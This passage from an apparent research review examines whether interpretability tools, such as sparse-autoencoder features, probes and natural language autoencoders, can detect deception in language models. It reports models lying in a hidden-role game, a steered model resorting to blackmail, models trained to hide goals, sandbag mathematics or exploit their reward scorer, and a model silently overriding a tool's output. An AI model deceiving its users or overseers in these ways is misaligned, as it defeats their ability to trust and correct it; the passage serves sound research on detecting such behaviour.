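If she edits only feature 4,117, D(z′ − z) is that feature's decoder column multiplied by the change in its activity. Steering usually sets the activity high, and ablation sets it to zero. The rest of the activation stays the same.

If a researcher passes b + Dz′ to the later layers without adding e, she can mistake the effect of losing e for the effect of editing a feature. Suppose a model gives users a false figure in 60 of 100 test conversations. Using the SAE's reconstruction with no feature edited lowers the count to 35, because the damaged model loses track of the task. Also setting feature 4,117 to zero lowers it to 33. If she compares 33 with 60, she will report that removing the "deception" feature prevented 27 false answers, although leaving out e accounts for 25 of them. Removing a feature for legal clauses instead would have given nearly the same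 result.

The shortcut changes the output even when the researcher edits nothing (z′ = z). In that case, the error-keeping formula gives h′ = h, so the output can't change.

The error e, which is kept when a feature is changed, may itself contain information about the concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) tested for this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", and measured how strongly the model preferred "Mary" to "John". They first replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, to see whether the reconstruction was enough for the task. They also replaced the activation with its average over many such sentences plus e, to see whether the model needed the reconstruction. If the model can still identify "Mary" after this second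 replacement, the SAE has missed something the model uses. Similarly, a model might go on lying after someone removes feature 4,117 because part of the mechanism is in e, which has no features and hence no labels.

The formula also doesn't guarantee that h′ resembles any activation the model would produce by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues list further controls. A researcher can push the activation equally far in unrelated directions, since a large enough push in any direction may disrupt a model. She can also use only values that the feature takes on real text, and check what else has changed in the model's behaviour.

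### A direction that works although the model does not use it

Makelov and colleagues had earlier found a subtler problem, which they described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). It arises in activation patching. A researcher runs the model on text A and stores the activation of some component, then runs the model on text B with the stored activation in place of the one B would have produced. She can also patch a single direction v, of length one, and leave the rest of B's activation alone:

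patched h_B = h_B + [(h_A − h_B) · v] v

Researchers can test a direction v in a model's activations by running the model on prompts A and B, then replacing the component of B's activation along v with A's. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can make the model answer B as it would have answered A even when v doesn't carry the information that makes the difference. This can happen when v combines a part that correlates with the concept but has no effect on the output with a part that affects the output but is normally dormant.

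A small invented example shows how this works. A model reads a story and judges whether a character is trustworthy. One of its components has an activation of just two numbers, (p, q). The number p is 1 for a story about a swindler and −1 for a story in which everyone is honest, but later layers ignore it. They respond strongly to q, but q is 0 on every ordinary text. The information that the model really uses reaches the output from elsewhere, as a number r, which is also 1 for swindlers and −1 for honest characters. The model's suspicion is

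s = 2q + r

and it distrusts the character if s is positive. For a swindler story the activation is (1, 0) and s = 1. For an honest story the activation is (−1, 0) and s = −1.

Now the researcher tests the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which is half p and half q. She patches it from the swindler story into the honest one. The two activations differ by (2, 0), whose component along v is √2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1). The honest story's activation becomes (0, 1), and

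s = 2 × 1 − 1 = 1

The model now distrusts an honest character, as it should if v were the deception direction. But patching p alone gives (1, 0) and leaves s at −1, and patching q alone changes nothing, because q is 0 in both stories. The patch along v turned part of the difference in p, which the model ignores, into a difference in q, which the model had never used.

The same direction passes other tests too. Its reading is 0.71 on every swindler story and −0.71 on every honest one, so it detects swindlers perfectly. If the researcher ablates it, the swindler story's activation changes from (1, 0) to (½, −½), and the honest story's changes from (−1, 0) to (−½, ½). This moves s from 1 to 0 for the swindler story and from −1 to 0 for the honest one, so the model no longer distinguishes them. She would probably report that v is both sufficient and necessary for the judgement, but in ordinary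 use the model makes that judgement from r alone.

She can catch the mistake by patching the two parts separately. Comparing the edited activation with natural ones would also help, since (0, 1) is far from both (1, 0) and (−1, 0). In a real network she doesn't know the two parts in advance, but where a component's output passes through a single weight matrix, she can calculate which part of v that matrix cancels out.

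SAE features are probably less prone to this illusion than directions that researchers find by searching for the largest patching effect, since such a search can favour blends like v. An SAE is trained on natural activations, in which q never varies, so its feature directions are unlikely to include q. Extreme steering could still produce the illusion, because a value far above the normal range might activate dormant parts of later layers.

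### Features that the model uses but can do without

Ablation can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose that either of two features is enough to make a model give false figures. If a researcher removes only one, the model still gives false figures, so each feature looks irrelevant when tested alone. The model stops giving false figures only when she removes both.

A known case of this is the GPT-2 Small circuit that completes the sentences about Mary and John. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, and some of them, the "name mover heads", copy the right name to the output. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who mapped the circuit in 2022, also found "backup name mover heads", which do little of this copying until someone disables the main ones, and then take over. Facts seem to have similar protection. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get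 a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

So if the model keeps lying after someone removes feature 4,117, the claim about its role may still be true. A researcher can remove the suspected features together, but removing many at once may damage the model generally, so she needs to compare the result with removing an equal number of unrelated features. Joshi and colleagues endorse testing both whether a component is sufficient, by restoring it in a run where the behaviour has failed, and whether it is necessary, by disrupting it in a run where the behaviour succeeds.

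A null result can also come from the choice of prompt, since a feature may affect the answer to one question and not another. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the two "green" features that look alike but behave differently. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, turning one feature down changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", and turning the other down changed nothing. But the second feature's strongest connections led to later features for hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. When they asked for the hex value of green and turned that feature down, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

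Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one feature in each group affecting the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to affect the answer. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when given only the texts on which the features were most active. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes barely improved the score (0.446), while adding the later features that it connects to improved it more (0.381). With all three kinds of information, the model scored 0.355. Labels are usually based on the top activating texts, but in this test those texts alone gave rankings little better than guessing. The sample is small, and Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

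They also studied several features related to "desperation" in Claude Haiku 4.5. One connected to later features about acting on desperation, and the rest to features about discussing it. Increasing the first feature's activity made the model resort to blackmail in a test scenario, but increasing the others' activity did not. Labels for "deception" also need to distinguish discussing deception from deceiving.

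### Labels written from outputs

If people want a label to predict a feature's effects, it makes sense to write the label from those effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The cheaper one, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction v by the weights that the model uses at its last step to give every token a score:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

Here W_U is that grid of weights, and LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model applies just before it. A language model then writes a label from the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. This method takes a single multiplication, but it skips every layer between the feature and the output, and it worked less well for features in early layers. The other method, TokenChange, intervenes on the model being studied by running it on 32 short passages with and without the feature held at a high value. The labelling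 model then receives the tokens whose scores changed most.

To test the labels, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had the model continue openings such as "I think" while steering it with the labelled feature or with one of two random features. A judge then read the label and chose which of the three sets of text it matched. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The best labels reached about 66% for features from SAEs trained on the residual stream and 45% to 50% for features from layers of neurons. Labels that drew on both inputs and outputs generally did best on this test and on a test of what activates the feature. The steering test is easy, though, for the same reason that random passages make a detection test easy. The label "deception" only has to fit its own feature's text better than it fits text from two random features, neither of which is likely to be about crime fiction.

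They also compared input-based and output-based labels by hand for 100 SAE features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for another 23%, the labels described different aspects of the feature that made sense together. One such feature was active on "References to political events and milestones" and promoted words for days, weeks and months. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation, so a reader could not have inferred the feature's output from a correct input label.

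Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron promotes that name for both a password cracker and a Gospel author. Its output is much simpler than its input, and its automated description, written from the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John. The neuron's relevant activity is negative, so it contributes the reverse of its fixed direction. Anyone who projected that direction onto the vocabulary without checking the sign should expect to find "John" among the tokens it suppresses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues include both the most promoted and the most suppressed tokens, but they acknowledge that they do not distinguish between promoting a concept and suppressing it.

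In their companion post, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by both their inputs and outputs, and found that these neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

Output-based methods are weak for a label like "deception" because they depend on the model's vocabulary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect them to work less well for features that words don't naturally express. When a model gives a user a false figure, it writes ordinary digits, and no token marks them as false. If feature 4,117 promotes "fraud", "liar" and "swindle", this shows only that the feature makes the model write about deception. To find out whether it also makes the model deceive, the researcher has to read the steered answers and check them against the information the model has.

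### How strongly researchers word their claims

Two papers from 2026 examine whether interpretability researchers claim more than such experiments support. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a norm from economics, where a paper that claims a causal effect has to state the assumptions under which its data would reveal one. They ask interpretability researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy meant to establish it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. One assumption for activation patching is that the patch doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits. This assumption fails in Makelov's illusion. One assumption for SAEs is that the dictionary recovers the model's own features.

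Lin and Liu's slogan is "Validation is not identification". A successful ablation shows that something changed, but concluding that the change reveals the mechanism requires further assumptions. They audited ten prominent papers and found none with a section on these assumptions. Five used a measure of success as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, including Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, which introduced the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Lin and Liu chose these ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers from only their titles, abstracts and publication details. They agreed just 57% of the time on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions. An abstract is unlikely to contain a whole section on assumptions, so not finding one there is weak evidence that the paper lacks it. Lin and Liu say that their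 case depends on the logic of causal claims, not on how common the omission is.

Joshi and colleagues measured wording more directly. In a pilot study, they placed each of 186 claims from 50 papers on Pearl's ladder twice, once for what the method could establish and once for what the words implied. "Activates on" belongs on the lowest rung, "causally affects" on the middle one, and "encodes", "represents" or "the circuit" on the top one. One of their top-rung examples is "This feature represents the concept of deception".

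Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% had wording that could imply more than the method supported. For 41.1% the gap was one rung, typically because a patching result was described in terms of what a component "encodes". For 12.4% it was two rungs, as when a researcher trains a probe and reports that the model represents something. Excluding gaps that came only from conventional phrases lowered the total to 47.0%. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps.

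These figures measure how readers could interpret the words, and Joshi and colleagues warn against using them as evidence that the findings are unreliable. Many researchers write "encodes" when they mean only that a probe can find the information. Claude Opus 4.5 did the original coding under human oversight. Seven language models repeated the coding and agreed moderately on the size of the gap (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Hedges did not lower a claim's rung, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". But the study had in mind readers like a safety engineer who sees only "represents deception" and cannot tell that the researcher meant something weaker.

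Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, take a more pragmatic view and would judge a method by how well it does on well-chosen tasks, not by whether it recovers the true variables. That seems right when the task is the only goal. Someone who only wants a chatbot that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge can see that changing the feature's activity produces one, whatever the feature represents. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail later. They compare the problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one, which nobody can do by weighing them.

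Lin and Liu's standard would require a researcher who says that feature 4,117 "controls deception" after steering it to report the values she set, the prompts she used and the number of answers that became false. She would also have to state her assumptions that the edit activated no dormant pathway and that her prompts varied deception independently of crime, and describe how she tested at least one of them. Finally, she would have to say that if these assumptions are wrong, she may still be able to change the model's answers but has no grounds for calling the feature "deception".

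## What do features labelled "deception" track?

Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet reported features related to lying, deception and power-seeking. The researchers warned against concluding much from the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A model that couldn't represent lying would struggle to follow the plot of *Othello*, so it would be surprising if a large model had no such features.

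A feature labelled "deception" might track text about deception, false statements, role-play, or the model's own attempt to mislead someone. Safety engineers care most about the last of these, but a labelling model given only the texts that activate the feature most strongly could produce the same label in all four cases.

### Telling the four readings apart

Stories about swindlers can't separate these readings. They are about deception, the swindlers say false things, and a model that writes their lines is playing a part and working out how to fool somebody. A researcher needs inputs in which only one of the four is present:

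| Input | Text about deception | False statement | Role-play | Attempt to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate lecture on a famous fraud | Yes | No | No | No |
| A copying exercise with the sentence "The Moon is larger than the Earth" | No | Yes | No | No |
| The model speaks as a ship's captain and gives correct tide times | No | No | Yes | No |
| The model sends a buyer true facts, chosen to hide a fault | No | No | No | Yes |

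Although the false figure in a spreadsheet distinguishes deception from crime fiction, it can't distinguish a feature for false statements from a feature for attempts to mislead, because both would be active on it.

If a model names the wrong president because its training data ended before the election, nothing inside it marks the answer as false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false. Under this definition, a knowing falsehood can be true if the model's belief is mistaken.

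Role-play is harder to separate from lying than the table suggests. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a benchmark prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a security breach, the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its ramrod-straight posture and steady voice, then assured him that everything was safe. The benchmark counts this answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues suspect that Gemini treated the prompt as a writing exercise. When they asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If Gemini was writing fiction, its answer resembles an actor's false lines on stage, which mislead nobody. It is also unclear whether the captain in the table speaks truly,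 since the model is not a captain.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini give up the claim, whereas a single request to stop role-playing almost always ended the benchmark personas. They conclude that the Qwen prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a deception feature that stayed off when Gemini said it would be working correctly.

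An attempt to mislead has to aim at somebody's beliefs. Smith and colleagues contrast a stick insect, whose body fools predators whatever the insect does, with a poker player who bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, falls between the two. It may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. One could test this by watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical.

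Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, proposes comparable experiments for language models. He imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies having done so, but nothing in the system favours the denial because of its effect on anyone. In a real model, a researcher can compare denying a trade that took place, which protects the gains, with confessing to a trade that never happened, which does not. If the model prefers the falsehood only when it protects gains, the benefit of misleading probably contributes to the preference. The researcher should measure that preference by the probabilities the model gives to each answer, since a model that favours the truth will still sometimes produce a lie when its answers are sampled at random.

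The experimenter can also vary what the listener knows. Shkolnikov found that this could change a model's preference for a deceptive answer in two families of open models, though other behaviour that looked deceptive was not produced by the mechanism it suggested. To test feature 4,117, the experimenter could keep the false figure fixed and tell the model, in half the trials, that the user already has the correct one. A feature for false statements should be equally active in both halves, whereas a feature for attempts to mislead should be less active when the model has been told that the user has the correct figure.

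### A game in which 38 models lied

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features with deception labels are active when a model lies, and whether changing them stops the lie. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden factions. Each model received a ready-made transcript that ended in the sixth round. The model was the secret leader of the Fascists, who win if the other players elect their leader president. Two players demanded to know whether it was a Liberal or a Fascist. An honest answer would probably lose the game. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them, so the model might win by lying.

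All 38 models lied at least once in 2 to 30 trials each. This is a weak criterion, and Grok 3 met it by lying in only 2 of 10 trials. The game's political theme didn't explain the lies, because all six models that played a version about snails and slugs also lied.

DeLeeuw and colleagues then examined Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. In most of the lies, these features stayed inactive:

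- 14971, "deception and betrayal"
- 1741, "falsehoods in political speech"
- 6442, "deception and manipulation"
- 10248, "misinformation in news contexts"

Only feature 5665, "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. This is not entirely clear, because an appendix lists features 14971 and 1741 among those "consistently flagged", though that may mean only that a keyword search found them.

The steering experiments used a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, with SAE features from Goodfire. DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 features, including ones with labels about deception, lying, scheming and identity, on a scale from −1 to +1. The model, whose secret role was leader of the slugs, kept saying "I am a Snail". It lied whether the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was at its minimum or its maximum. But when they turned down a feature for bananas, the model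 stopped mentioning bananas.

There were three exceptions. Turning three features down together as far as possible occasionally prevented the lie, but made the model much less coherent. Raising "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that resembled public apologies. Raising "People falling for deception or trickery" to its maximum could make the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly.

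### Wrong labels, a distributed mechanism or a weak test

One possible explanation for these failures is that the labels describe a topic, while the researchers were looking for an act. "I am a Snail" is a lie, but it isn't about lying, so we wouldn't expect a feature for text about deception to activate on it. This would also explain the success with bananas, since removing a topic is enough to stop a model from mentioning bananas, but a model can lie without mentioning deception. Similarly, Goel and colleagues found that most of their "desperation" features led to discussing desperation and only one led to acting on it.

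How to interpret these results depends largely on which tokens DeLeeuw and colleagues measured. The game's rules explicitly mention deception, and the other players accuse one another of hidden agendas. A feature for text about deception should be active while the model reads those passages, even if it is inactive when the model answers. If the features were inactive on those passages too, their labels were wrong even as descriptions of the input.

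Another possibility is that lying in this game depends on many features at once, so that changing one makes little difference. The run in which turning down three features together sometimes stopped the lie fits this idea, but general damage to the model would explain it equally well. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to turn down three unrelated features just as far and see how often the lie disappeared. They also suggest that the features that produce the lie may be inseparable from those needed to play the game, in which case they had found the mechanism in some of the incoherent runs.

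The test may also have been too weak to show much about deception. The main prompt opens by telling the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning. The model was therefore following instructions to play a character who lies, in a game where the other players existed only as text. A feature that tracks real attempts to mislead might correctly stay inactive there. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction prevents any claim about spontaneous deception. They also had no budget for computing, lost some records when a website closed, and ran too few trials of most models for statistical significance. Because they measured feature activity in Gemma but steered features in Llama, they didn't show that any one feature was both inactive during lies and unable to prevent them when steered.

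The mismatch between topic and act seems to me the most likely of these explanations, since it accounts for both the bananas and the snails. But it can't explain everything, because the feature for people who fall for tricks did make the model lie when its activity was high enough. A feature can cause lies without being needed for them, and most of this experiment tested only whether the features were needed.

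DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the feature labels. They gave Llama 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading and found that the overall pattern of SAE activity separated answers in which the model made the trade from refusals. They present this as a promising signal for assessing risk. However, the features that differed most in the smaller of their two SAEs had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data". An answer that places a trade contains a quantity and a transaction, and a refusal usually doesn't, so the separation may reflect what the answers contain. The experiment also didn't compare lies with honest answers.

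### "Deception" features and claims of experience

A second experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, also using Goodfire's features, found large effects. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) examined whether a model that claims to have experiences is just playing a part. They told the model to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding its output back into its input. Then they asked it to say, as honestly as possible, whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment.

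They steered features with labels about deception and role-play while the model answered. These included "Acts of deception and dishonesty", "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona" and "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", which DeLeeuw's experiment also used. They tested six features one at a time, at strengths from −0.6 to +0.6, with ten runs at each strength. They also ran 50 trials suppressing and 50 amplifying two to four randomly chosen features together. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of trials when they suppressed the features and in 16% when they amplified them.

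Berg and colleagues argue that if the model's claims to have experiences were role-play, amplifying role-play features should have made those claims more common. Since amplifying the features made the claims rarer, they suggest that the model may be role-playing when it *denies* having experiences. They don't claim that the model is conscious.

The argument relies on the labels, and the main check on them was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. With the features suppressed, 44% of answers were truthful, compared with 20% when they were amplified, and the model was more truthful under suppression in 28 of 29 categories. So the features affect more than talk about consciousness. But this comparison doesn't show whether suppression made the model more truthful than usual or amplification made it less so. It also doesn't distinguish between the readings, because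 a model will give more false answers if it tends towards falsehood, plays an unreliable character, or tries to mislead the user.

In other controls, Berg and colleagues gave the model prompts about Roman history or the concept of consciousness, or no preparation at all. The model never claimed experience, whichever way they steered it, so it is unlikely that suppression simply leads the model to say yes. They also tested whether suppression might undo safety training, which teaches many models to deny being conscious. They steered the same features on violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm prompts and saw no general effect. Most scores stayed near the bottom of a five-point scale, though amplification raised toxicity from 1.00 to 2.05.

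These controls change the prompt or the subject but keep the same features. A random-feature control would show how much any steering of the same size changes the answers. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), which examines attempts to stop models from leaking personal data such as email addresses, uses random controls that leave the text equally coherent. It also cites Ronge and colleagues, who found that the effects of steering Llama 3.1 varied a good deal with the layer, strength and context. The effects in Berg's experiment may also depend on these factors.

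"Suppression" here also differs from removing a feature (ablation), which does nothing if the feature is already off. Suppression steers with a negative strength, so it still pushes the activation backwards along the feature's direction, to a place the feature can't reach by itself because its activity is never negative. The 96% figure therefore measures the effect of that push, and doesn't show that a deception feature was already active and preventing the claims.

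Some labels fit the model's replies badly. One of the six features is labelled "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature". If the label described the feature's effect, amplifying the feature should make the model hide that it is a machine. Instead, the model denied being conscious, and the sample denials from amplified runs include "I am a machine processing language, not experiencing." Others refer to pretence, such as "My words are a fabrication of awareness" and a remark about maintaining "the illusion of awareness", as one would expect if the features track text about deception. This reading doesn't obviously explain the truthfulness scores, but it doesn't require assuming that the model was lying about its experiences.

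Berg's and DeLeeuw's results can be compared directly only if both groups steered the same feature. Both steered something labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" in the same model, but McCann's collisions show that different features can share a label. Matching index numbers would establish that the feature is the same. If it is, the two results are compatible as long as the feature affects how the model describes itself and has little to do with lying to win a game.

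Two studies include the control that Berg's experiment needs, a comparison with random steering. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) uses transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to reproduce what a layer computes. It compares steering a group of deception features with steering randomly chosen groups of the same size from the same dictionary. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), steering meant to suppress deception turned fabricated answers from Llama 3.1 70B into honest ones far more often than random steering did. The model had fabricated these answers without being told to lie, which avoids one weakness of the Secret Agenda game. Such fabrications were rare, so the result rests on a small number of scenarios and the rates are uncertain. The finding supports a causal effect on honesty, but more than one label fits that effect.

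### Do SAE features make lies easier to detect?

If SAEs separate a model's concepts cleanly, a detector that uses their features should find lies more easily than one that uses ordinary activations. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared the two in Gemma 2 27B in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of honest answers, fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. In the first, the model claims something false about itself, such as being human, because the prompt tells it to. In the second, it denies knowing the user's gender, a secret it learned in training. In the third, it picks a wrong answer to a question about dangerous knowledge. In the fourth, it denies knowing how to do something hazardous.

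The score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns give a ceiling. For these, Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on examples of the same kind of lie, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the answer had been deceptive.

| Kind of lie | Simple probe, activations | Simple probe, SAE features | Ceiling, activations | Ceiling, SAE features |
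|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denies knowing user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answer on a dangerous topic | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denies dangerous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Probes trained on SAE features did no better than probes trained on ordinary activations, and on three of the four kinds of lie neither did better than chance. The SAE probes could use all 131,072 features in the dictionary, whatever their labels, so they could have used a feature that was active on every kind of lie and on nothing else, had there been one. The ceiling scores show that the lies were detectable, but probes trained on one kind of lie mostly failed to detect the others.

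In a different model, Mistral Small 3.1, five types of probe did worse than guessing on denials of dangerous knowledge. They scored between 0.12 and 0.19, so they usually rated the lie as more honest than the truth. Moustafa and colleagues interpret this as a reversal in how the model represents the two kinds of lie. Alternatively, the probes may have learned to associate cautious wording with honesty, and a false "I don't know how to do that" sounds cautious. Either way, a single direction called "deception" would give the wrong answer on one kind of lie or the other. The word "deception", like "jade", may refer to more than one kind of thing.

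Smith and colleagues had expected something like this. They doubt that simpler kinds of deception share one mechanism, and note that a model could behave deceptively without any common internal cause. They also argue that researchers can't yet properly test a detector for strategic deception, because they lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest. A model's written reasoning can supply such examples, but a detector trained on them may learn to recognise only deception that the model puts into words. Training a model to hold a secret belief doesn't solve this problem either, because researchers still have to check that it holds the belief.

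### Starting from the definition

Hollinsworth and colleagues get much better results by dropping the label "deception" and targeting only knowing falsehoods. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In most transcripts, evidence that a statement is false appears earlier in the same transcript, so a reader can check the answer without knowing what the model believes. They trained probes on these transcripts and tested the probes on lies that no reader could detect.

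In the clearest test, two versions of one model denied having a certain hidden goal, in the same words. One version had learned to pursue that goal and to deny it, so its denial was a lie. The other didn't have the goal, so its denial was true. With the models' reasoning removed, the probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest ones.

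The probe could have detected some other difference between the two versions, since training had changed their weights in different ways. A second test reduces this worry by comparing denials from a single version, some about a goal it has and some about goals it lacks. Across eight versions with different goals, the AUROC was above 0.9 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that concealed the user's gender, and 0.63 for one meant to do badly at mathematics on purpose. Cooney and colleagues, who made seven of the eight versions, had earlier found probes ineffective in this setting. A simpler method is to ask the model whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gives to admitting and denying a lie. This did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908.

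The failure on mathematics illustrates the difficulty that Smith and colleagues describe. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was right and that the model didn't necessarily believe it had the hidden goal. Their evidence is results from other tools that read the model's activations, and a rise in the AUROC to 0.93 once the model has seen an example of its own hidden behaviour. They may well be correct. But when a detector's output conflicts with the belief researchers assumed the model had, they have to decide which is wrong, and the test then depends partly on their standards for belief-like states.

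Another version of the model promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers and denied doing so. The probe detected this lie almost perfectly. When the prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved like the original and again denied the goal, but the probe flagged only 2% of these denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's "free-tier" persona doesn't believe it has the goal. Whether the denial is false may therefore depend on which persona is speaking.

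This is the strongest evidence here that something inside a model tracks the model's own falsehoods, but it doesn't validate a feature labelled "deception". The probes are classifiers that learn from examples, and the most powerful ones combine many tokens and layers, so there may be no single direction to name. Hollinsworth and colleagues also defined their target before training probes to detect it, whereas an SAE researcher finds a direction and then looks for a word to describe it. Their target leaves out misleading statements that are true, such as those of the seller who hides a fault behind well-chosen facts.

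An SAE researcher could still use the pair of identical denials, only one of which is a lie. If feature 4,117 tracks text about deception, it should be equally active on both, because the words are the same. If it is active only on the lie, she has evidence that it tracks something about the model, and can then test whether that is falsehood or the attempt to mislead.

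## Are free-text descriptions of activations more reliable than short labels?

The label "deception" doesn't specify who is deceiving whom, or whether the model is only reading about deception, but a sentence can. In 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that describes an activation in several sentences, without using a dictionary of features. These descriptions have helped investigators find the causes of some odd behaviour. But each description makes many more claims than a label does, and most of the specific claims that researchers could check were false.

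### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is English text. An NLA consists of two language models, each adapted from a copy of the model under study.

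The describing model receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with a single activation in place of the embedding of one of the prompt's tokens. It then writes four or five short passages, without seeing the text that produced the activation. The rebuilding model, a copy of the original network that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads only these passages. A learned formula converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

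Training tries to make the average error as small as possible:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to length one, z is the description, and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. Researchers usually report the share of variance explained:

share = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the share is 0.7.

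The rebuilding model learns by ordinary regression, while the describing model learns by reinforcement. The describing model samples descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that lead to good reconstructions. The loss doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable. In early experiments that began with unmodified copies of the model, some runs ended in garbled text even though reconstruction had improved.

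Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on English examples. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" there. Claude sees only the text, not the activations, so its answers are guesses. The describing model learns to produce Claude's answer from the activation, and the rebuilding model learns the reverse. This initial training alone explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and joint training raises that to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty discourages the describing model from drifting far from the style it first learned.

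### Findings that other methods confirmed

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, often before the prompt contained any plausible cue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples.

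In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 and relied on that answer. A separate method, which traces how SAE features influence an output, supported this account. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Even with full sentences to read, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to interpret what the word referred to, and they took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

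The method has also passed tests in which the experimenters knew the answer. Anthropic gave automated auditors a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Auditors with an NLA could identify the cause without access to the training data, whereas SAEs did not reliably help. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They used an NLA to describe how each model's activations differed from the original model's, and this recovered the word for most of the models.

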